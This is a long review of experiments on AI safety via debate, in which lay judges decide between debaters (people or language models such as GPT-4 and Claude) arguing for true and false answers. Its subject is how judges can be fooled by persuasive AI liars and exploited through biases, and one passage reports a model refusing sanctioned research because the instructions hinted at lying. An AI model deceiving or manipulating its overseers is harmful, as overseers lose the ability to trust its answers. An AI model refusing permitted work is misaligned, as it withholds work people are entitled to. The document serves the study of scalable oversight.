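# How well ordinary people judge debates between more knowledgeable debaters

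## What is being asked, and how can it be measured?

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer on their own. Two systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than they do, the judge, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the idea as a training method in which the debaters play repeatedly and the judge's verdicts determine their reward. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system trained to win debates should learn to answer honestly, because its opponent could easily win by refuting a lie.

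Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrated the game with an assistant that helps people choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge may well prefer Bali at first, but Alaska looks better once its debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins. The two could have argued about the heat or the length of the flight instead, but the judge hears none of that. If both debaters are good at predicting which arguments win, the omission does little harm, because the Alaska debater would have made a stronger case if there were one.

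In theory, the same method works for questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below a large limit. One debater states the total, along with the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They split that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty splits. The judge can tell an honest count from a dishonest one by doing some addition and checking one number. Questions about holidays or medical opinions are harder to divide into parts this way, and the people who judge debates about them have biases that a test for primes does not.

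### The 2019 question

Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists to work on. The first was "How skilled are people as judges by default?" They wanted to know whether using a randomly chosen, untrained person as the judge would produce an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people want. They worried that such a person might fall for convincing but fallacious reasoning, and that the AI would then learn to use it.

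Only the judge is picked at random in this set-up. Training rewards whatever persuades that particular judge, so the debaters who matter are those who have learned either to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses (now called judge hacking). If the debaters were also picked at random, the honest side might usually win simply because few people have practice at lying, and the experiment would not show whether more practised debaters could learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell therefore asked about the best available play: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?"

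It is harder to find out how well judges would do against the best possible debaters than to measure how often they are right in a particular set of debates. Experimenters can have debaters practise against each other, keep the ones who win most, and only then measure the judges. Even so, there may be a better lie that none of the debaters has thought of. A new task may also mean finding new debaters or retraining the old ones, which adds time and cost.

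A similar problem affects the choice of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that trained debaters could steer towards the kinds of question that people get wrong. A judge who is rarely wrong on everyday questions might then often be wrong in a debate.

### Why the judge's ability might matter so much

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. It should help people judge better than they would alone if they have a bias but will set it aside once a debater points it out, or if they can check a fact but would not have known where to look. But if a judge welcomes any argument that flatters a prejudice, debaters will learn to supply such arguments, and the verdicts will be more biased than the judge's unaided opinion. On this model, debate works only with judges above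 some threshold of ability. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness" and called the idea speculative.

The theoretical argument from prime counting generalises, and it implies that once judges are skilled enough, the main limit is the debaters' ability. Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are that skilled. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what one already believes.

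By 2019 Irving and Askell had further doubts about the model itself, which they called only intuition. There might be a wide middle region where debate partly works, rather than a sharp threshold. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall short on many of them. The second possibility is more troublesome for experimenters, because a good result on one kind of question would then be weak evidence about other kinds.

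### What a valid test needs

Proponents of debate want to use it on questions whose answers can't be checked any other way, so nobody can score the judge on those questions. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. People would play the debaters, because the AI systems of 2019 could not yet hold a debate in ordinary language.

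The wrong answer also has to be plausible. Askell gave the example of asking whether it is raining when the judge can look outside. Everybody gets it right, so the experimenters learn nothing about judging. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, met this condition with detective stories. Each story has a known culprit, and the wrong answer is the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious.

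The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge could do as well by asking direct questions. The judge must also be able to check something. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will, arguing about heads or tails is useless. Irving and Askell added that a complete proof should not fit within the length limit, because a debater who could write one out would not need a debate.

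Finally, the judge should have only the arguments to go on when deciding who is lying. Irving and Askell ran into this problem with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge sees a blank screen. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. In informal play the honest side won most of the time. But a judge could get around the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is harder for someone inventing a picture than for someone describing a real one. An AI might not have that difficulty, in which case a win of this sort would not carry over to AI debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had submitted theirs.

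It is difficult to meet all these requirements at once. Questions must be neither too easy nor too hard, and people who know a subject well enough to debate it may be poor at lying about it. Poor lying is the most worrying problem because it makes judges look better than they are, and Irving and Askell mainly feared that experiments would wrongly appear to succeed.

Researchers tried a few informal expert debates at OpenAI on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges, and found that details can greatly affect the result. One debate asked whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal (roughly, whether a computer that can make random choices can quickly solve problems that an ordinary one cannot). The debaters could quote a short piece of a mathematical definition from Wikipedia, but nothing from a page that answered the question. To prevent facial expressions and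 similar cues from influencing the judges, the researchers wrote a full transcript with little input from the layperson in the room and then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake.

In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed that a fast method exists. The honest debater defended the view that both debaters held, that the time needed probably grows exponentially. After many digressions, the debate narrowed to one step of the supposed method. The honest debater quoted a sentence from Wikipedia to argue that this step broke a basic rule of quantum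 mechanics, that probabilities must add up to one. Several more people then read the transcript, and all the judges identified the honest debater.

Two debates are too few to show that letting judges ask questions solves the problem, and the topic changed between them as well as the rules. The second debate also met the first condition only loosely, because no proof settled the question and the "right" answer was what two experts believed at the time. Irving and Askell said that the published transcripts were examples and not real data.

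### What the numbers mean

Most later experiments measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer the experimenters know to be correct. When there are two answers, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on average.

An accuracy figure means little without an unaided baseline, the accuracy of people who answer the same questions without hearing any arguments. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, a gain of about 7 points. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, it rose from 41.3%, worse than a coin flip, to 57.6%, a gain of about 16 points. Judges in the later study improved more, even though their final accuracy was lower.

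Researchers can get the baseline from a separate group of people or, as both of these studies did, by asking each judge for an answer before the debate. Asking beforehand shows who changed their mind and in which direction, though people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Michael and colleagues kept the baseline close to chance by using questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They also estimated an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5%, because some answers marked as correct were disputable.

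Many studies also compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%. A judge who believes truthful advisers 90% of the time and lying ones 60% of the time is right in 90% of the truthful cases and 40% of the lying cases, and so scores (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. A warier judge, who believes truthful advisers 50% of the time and lying ones 20% of the time, also scores (50 + 80) / 2 = 65%. The score depends on the gap between the two rates of belief, so raising or lowering both rates equally doesn't change it.

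Judges can therefore do well in consultancy because the advisers lie badly. Michael and colleagues tried both people and GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, as advisers. Human liars fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Overall, judges were right 80% of the time with the AI adviser and 74% with human advisers. That six-point difference isn't evidence that people are good at supervising AI, because a bad lie makes the wrong answer easier to rule out, and a more capable system would presumably lie better.

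Later experiments disagree about how much debate helps, and they did not all compare it with the same thing. Some compared it with people answering unaided, and others with consultancy, in which a judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to both comparisons. People who read a debate see more information than people who answer unaided, so they may do better because of the facts the debaters revealed rather than the contest between them. Beating consultancy may show only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. The researchers instead propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If a judge gives a truthful adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying adviser's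 answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A score of zero would mean that the AI does as well by lying as by telling the truth. This measure is closer to what matters in training, though it still depends on how well the AI in the experiment can lie.

Blind trust also scores 50% only because the adviser is made to lie half the time. In open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend, blind trust can score much higher. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who believed every word would have scored over 90% without checking anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore ask whether a method beats simply deferring to the AI. In one of their experiments the AI was right on 75% of the questions,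 so a judge had to score above 75% to add anything.

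## Do arguments from both sides help people answer questions about a text they have not read?

A simple way to give debaters more knowledge than the judge is to let only the debaters read a story. Four reading comprehension experiments between 2022 and 2024 used this setup. Arguments from both sides did not help judges in the first two, but in the later two, judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

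All four experiments drew their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions, most of them about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Freelance writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other people then read the whole text with no time limit and answered the questions, to check whether each had one clear answer. Five more people saw each question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five seconds to choose an answer. If most of these hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into a hard subset, which makes up half of the collection. Careful readers could still answer most of the hard questions. In a sample of the collection, the majority vote of three new readers was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 93.5% of all questions.

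The collection meets several of the conditions for a valid test. The answers are known, the wrong options are plausible, and the stories are too long to quote in full. But the debaters' only advantage is that they have read the story. They don't need to reason better than the judge or know a difficult subject, so these experiments cover only one way an AI system might know more than its supervisor.

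### Judges who could search the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported the first experiment in April 2022, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever a judge chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, so they had a reason to make wrong answers convincing. The writers on the two sides worked separately and did not reply to each other.

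The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of 400 workers who took a short reading test, 249 scored above 90% and 194 went on to judge. They had no training in judging debates, though the test had removed the weaker readers. Each judge had 90 seconds with the full story, which they could search, and then 30 seconds to settle on an answer. The judges rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with extracts from both sides, and the story with the extracts and the arguments.

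Parrish and colleagues grouped the questions by which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting, and reported accuracy for each of the three groups. About half of the questions are in the top row.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story alone | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
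| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The extracts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers interpreted as no clear effect. Lack of time probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help. Judges who saw the arguments gave half of their answers within 57 seconds, and allowing 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot rounds.

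For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Correct and incorrect arguments were about equally long, so length did not help judges tell which were correct. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they had decided to ignore them, some only after finding them misleading. The other 19 gave unclear answers. Judges who ignored the arguments were no more or less accurate than those who used them.

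Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies, because a judge who reads two separate arguments never sees either side expose the other's mistakes. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022), in which a new group of writers added a counter-argument to each of the earlier arguments. The researchers chose the judges more carefully this time, hiring 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, giving them a trial task, and keeping the 16 who did best. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

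Judges who saw the story and the extracts chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were correct 72.8% of the time, or 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments too. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them. The arguments had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining paid best unless judges were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

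Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. When members of the team rated a sample of the arguments, every type averaged more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But the experiment had only 16 judges, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In 2023 Michael and colleagues ran hidden-text debates, in which the judge could see only the extracts of the story that the debaters quoted. The software highlighted these extracts to show that they were genuine. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and gave the probability that each debater's answer was correct, which the debaters could see. The judge decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly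 reduced their score. On average, a debate took 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They learned the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They had far more practice at weighing arguments than most people, though they were not experts on the stories.

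One of the published transcripts shows how the exchange could help. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The truthful debater said Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the opponent said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The opponent quoted Pashkov saying that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge gave the wrong answer a probability of 70%. The judge later asked the truthful debater to show how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice taken from the Cubans. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the adviser defended the wrong answer and the judge believed it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges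 help.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). A second analysis, which allowed for differences between judges, gave p = 0.0487, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A critic on an online forum called this headline result weak, and the data partly support that criticism. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The experiment had four conditions, and the researchers reported a significant difference in accuracy only for this pair. They also collected the debates from February to August but did not develop the consultancy procedure until June, so the participants and their experience differed between the two. One of the researchers replied on the forum that many of the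 mistakes in debates looked avoidable with more careful judging, which was not true of consultancy. The researcher added that two members of the team had judged 36 debates without a mistake. This suggests that careful judges can do very well, but it also means the other judges were right only about 80% of the time.

Michael and colleagues noted the causes of judges' mistakes, often finding more than one per mistake. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the truthful debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the truthful side. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's latest reasoning. In consultancy, the main problem was failure to get the key evidence out of a lying adviser, which happened in 52% of the mistakes. These percentages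 are rough because there were only about 25 mistakes in each condition. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate were also overconfident, since they were right only 88% of the time.

The researchers repeated both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates, compared with 84% of the human ones. In consultancy, judges did better with GPT-4 than with human advisers, at least partly because GPT-4 lied so poorly. Michael and colleagues suggest that greater skill helps the judge in debate but hurts the judge in consultancy, where nobody exposes a good lie. The pattern fits that explanation, but the difference between human and AI debates was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was also a poor debater in other ways. It quoted only about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted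 repeated earlier quotations.

### AI debaters and a larger gain

By 2024 AI debaters had improved enough to produce a clearer result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the same model. It wrote 16 possible arguments for each turn, and a second copy that had not seen the story chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

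The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers through a staffing company that had vetted them for general reasoning skill. The recruits spent a week practising on easier questions and were shown the correct answers afterwards. In the second week they judged hard questions without feedback. The researchers then kept 21, dropping those who agreed least with the other judges and those who wrote poor explanations. They deliberately did not select for accuracy, but later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave very similar results, so the filter had still removed many of the less accurate judges.

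In the main test, which used 47 questions and 953 judgements, judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a consultancy. In a later experiment with 24 different questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Because the questions differed, the 28-point gain from debate is approximate, but it is too large to be explained by a slightly easier set of questions, particularly since accuracy in the team's earlier rounds of debates ranged from 86% to 92%. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98% with the best methods.

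Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. They ran a tournament between 20 versions of AI debaters and rated each by how often an AI judge picked its answer. Debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts, because they improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, however, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Supervisors could use the debate ratings in training even when they don't know the correct answer, because the ratings depend only on who wins.

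The evidence from human judges is more limited. People judged debates less accurately when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than when they were GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model. Accuracy was almost the same with the two weaker models, although AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and AI judges. The human results therefore show that the strong debater helped more than the two weaker ones, but not that every increase in persuasiveness helps. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a much weaker form of optimisation than training a debater over many thousands of debates.

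### Why the results differ

The judges in the 2022 study could look for the answer in the story themselves. With the story alone, they were already right between 62% and 70% of the time, and a judge who finds the decisive passage hardly needs an argument about it. Judges who could not see the text started close to chance, so a debate could improve their accuracy much more.

The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested what arguments add when the judge already has extracts chosen by both sides, while Khan and colleagues compared a whole debate, including its quotations, with no information at all. In a similar comparison using the April 2022 results, between the story alone and the story, extracts and arguments together, judges also gained, but only by 1 to 5 points. Consultancy is different again, because the judge gets only the extracts that one side wants to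 show.

Michael and colleagues thought that live exchange was another reason for their better result. Their judges could ask about whatever confused them, and debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie. Later evidence gives only limited support to the idea that judges' questions helped. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without comments from the judge, and accuracy was the same. Replies between debaters may still matter, since both versions included them. However, the October 2022 counter-arguments had not helped judges who could search the story.

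Differences between the judges probably explain little of why the experiments had different results. Each experiment used similar or identical groups of judges with and without debate, so choosing better judges should mostly raise both scores. The October 2022 judges were the best half of their group, and the arguments still did not help them. Selection matters more for how far the results apply to ordinary people. The least selected judges were the Mechanical Turk workers, and nobody tested people like them in the hidden-text setting. The 84% and 88% figures come from people with debating experience or from paid workers who had been vetted, given practice and filtered. Their scores may also be close to the highest these questions allow. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides about the New York University work, Bowman thought there might be little easy room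 for improvement on QuALITY and called for harder questions.

### Do the quotations do the work?

The hidden-text setting depends on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. The later gains may therefore have come from the quotations, with the arguing adding little or nothing.

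Several results suggest that quotations help judges more than arguments do. In the April 2022 experiment, the extracts helped and the arguments did not. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. In the same team's test with AI judges, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. The researchers' explanation is that free writing gives the side defending the wrong answer more ways to mislead. Nobody has repeated this test with human judges, who may respond differently.

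The amount of quotation, however, can't explain why debate did better than consultancy. In the 2023 experiment, human advisers quoted more per round than the two debaters together, about 402 characters against 362. Consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debates only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after debates. The difference seems to come from who chooses the extracts. A lying adviser can leave out the passage that settles the question, while in a debate the opponent has a strong reason to quote it. The errors that Khan and colleagues found fit this account. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the truthful debater had chosen quotations badly. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer.

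The benefit may therefore come from having two opponents search the story for evidence, even if their commentary adds little. None of the four experiments tested this by showing some human judges a full hidden-text debate and others only its quotations. Even that test would only partly separate the quotations from the arguing, because debaters often choose quotations in reply to an opponent or a judge. In the Pashkov case, the truthful debater quoted the line about the invoice only after the judge asked how he framed the Cubans.

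## Does debate help people judge claims about the real world?

In the reading experiments, the answer was in the story and the software could confirm that a quotation was genuine. Usually no single text settles a question about the real world. The judge lacks the relevant knowledge or skill and has to decide whether to believe what the debaters say about code, medicine or physics. The judge may also have an opinion about the question before the debate starts, called a prior belief, which may be wrong.

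### Judges who could not program

In 2024 researchers at New York University tried to test debate across a large gap in skill. They showed people with no programming experience a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the code would produce. AI models acted as the debaters and as the advisers in consultancy. The judges could also use a search engine.

The team ran two pilots with five judges each. Every judge did two debates and two consultancies, so each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder questions and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

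The models were bad at lying. One piece of code counted the sentences that began with "I", so the answer for the input "Hello world" was zero. The adviser defending "one" said that the code applied an "abstract evaluative condition", and the judge noticed that the adviser could not explain what this meant. Another adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5. One debater argued for its opponent's answer. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the instructions hinted at lying, so the team had to remove those hints. On the harder questions, the models defending the correct answer also made many mistakes.

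The team dropped the project in this form, but its author did not count the result against debate. The experiment was meant to imitate an AI system that can easily mislead a person who knows less. For that to work, judges had to do badly in consultancy, but they did well. If a single dishonest consultant can't fool the judge, adding an opponent can't help much. This reasoning is sound, but it also means the pilots provide no evidence for debate. With ten debates each, the pilots could have detected only a very large effect anyway.

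### When an AI explains both sides

In an earlier experiment, the AI was often wrong even though no one had told it to lie. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and asked each person to mark 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them hard to judge. One group of 16 saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time. Another group also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation and was right 74% of the time.

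A third group saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one for each side, and no verdict. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had seen the verdict. When the verdict was right, the group was right 73% of the time, compared with 87% for people who had seen the verdict. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people who believed every verdict would have scored 78%. Weighting the results by that share gives an overall accuracy of about 69% with both sides and 76% with the verdict and its single explanation.

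The explanations were not a full debate, because neither side replied to the other. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to defend its assigned side, which made the answer obvious. But one example shows why judges need trustworthy quotations. The false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. One explanation put him third and the other fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. He was fifth, but people could not tell that from the explanations. Another group read ten Wikipedia passages instead and was right 73% of the time, at least as often as the people who read both explanations, though they took about two and a half minutes per claim.

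### Prior beliefs about COVID-19

Later experiments support Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people for their views on eight political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal, and then had them rate an argument for each. People could tell good arguments from bad ones, but the largest effect of their beliefs on the ratings was bigger than the largest effect of the arguments' quality. Debate judges might find it easier to set a belief aside, because they see both sides of a question with a known answer, while the people in these experiments rated single arguments on questions of opinion.

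Rahman and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific and chose 68, half of whom had mainstream views. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

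The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could rely only on the arguments. The 448 debates and 448 consultancies each lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
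| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, not with the judges' first answers. Compared with their first answers, both groups improved by about 7 points in debates. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13). The conference version of the paper also covers climate change, and gives 15.2 points as the largest advantage for mainstream judges.

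Another weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but careful people may learn more from any exchange. This makes the 10-point advantage over consultancy harder to interpret. The 7-point gain is less affected because it compares the same people's answers before and after, though less careful judges might gain less.

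The study is also a limited test of whether debate can overcome false beliefs. Sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as mainstream judges', so their general views about the pandemic had not caused many extra errors on these claims.

### Ten little-known topics

Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a wrong general belief would matter more. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research, then gave up.

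The study had 507 participants across its conditions, all recruited through Prolific. Each saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. Participants chose one of the two statements before reading and again afterwards.

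Participants also said what they believed about the topic in general, for instance whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, to see whether debate corrected mistakes or created them. If one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. In the main debate condition, 47 people started with the right general belief and 45 with the wrong one. In the consultancy condition, the numbers were 48 and 32.

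Only the general beliefs were balanced in this way. On the specific question, 41.3% of the debate group chose the correct statement at first, compared with 51.3% of the consultancy group. Accuracy then rose to 57.6% in the debate group and fell to 48.8% in the consultancy group, a drop small enough to be chance.

Judges' accuracy showed a statistically significant improvement after debate (p = 0.028), but it was still not clearly better than guessing. Of the 92 final answers, 53 (58%) were correct, and with a group of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 68%. People who started with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, but were still wrong more often than right.

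Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether people did better after debate than after consultancy. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate, but with groups this small, the true difference could be anything from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate. The changes in accuracy favour debate more clearly, by about 19 points. A simple test on the published counts gives p of about 0.03, before correcting for multiple comparisons. However, the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve.

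Two other groups in the study also answered before and after reading a debate, then went on to discuss the question. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant alone. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This is probably a better estimate than the main result. The gain of about 10 points is smaller, but the final accuracy is more clearly above chance.

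Each debater had to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement, which may have made lying harder. In the debate about American policy, the truthful debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The opponent had to claim that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, and replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A debater free to choose its own lie could have accepted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

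### Debate mostly protects correct answers

The two studies used different questions and AI models, but their results have something in common. The last two columns of this table are based on the number of people who changed their answers in each direction.

| Study and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
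| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 46% | 31% |
| Ten topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Ten topics, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, but far fewer people gave up a correct answer with debate. A second debater gives people who are already right a reason not to switch. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser argued against their first answer. They switched more often when the adviser was right, but a wrong adviser still talked them out of a correct answer about half the time.

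This also means the benefit of debate depends on what the judge believes at first. In both studies, judges started with the correct answer roughly half the time or more, except in the main debate group of the second study. On questions where almost everybody starts out wrong, debate would have to work mainly by correcting mistakes, and in both studies it corrected fewer than half of the judges' mistakes.

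Judges in both studies scored well below the 88% accuracy that judges reached in the hidden-text setting. Several differences could explain this, including how the judges were selected and how difficult the questions were. The judges of real-world claims also had no verified quotations to rely on.

### Do the corrections carry over to related questions?

If debate corrects a general misunderstanding, people should also do better on related questions that nobody debated. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. After the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the new question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

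These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the question they had read about. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, however, because the result was not clearly better than chance and the true difference between the two groups could be around 15 points in either direction. The rule about general beliefs also made the test easier. Anyone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers already knows much of what they need to answer the question about the accident.

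### Using confidence and votes

A supervisor who can't trust every verdict could keep only the ones the judge is confident about. In the second study, people who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time, and those who were at least 85% confident were right 75.0% of the time. Confidence helps identify the better verdicts, but people were still overconfident. The 85% threshold also excludes almost three quarters of the verdicts.

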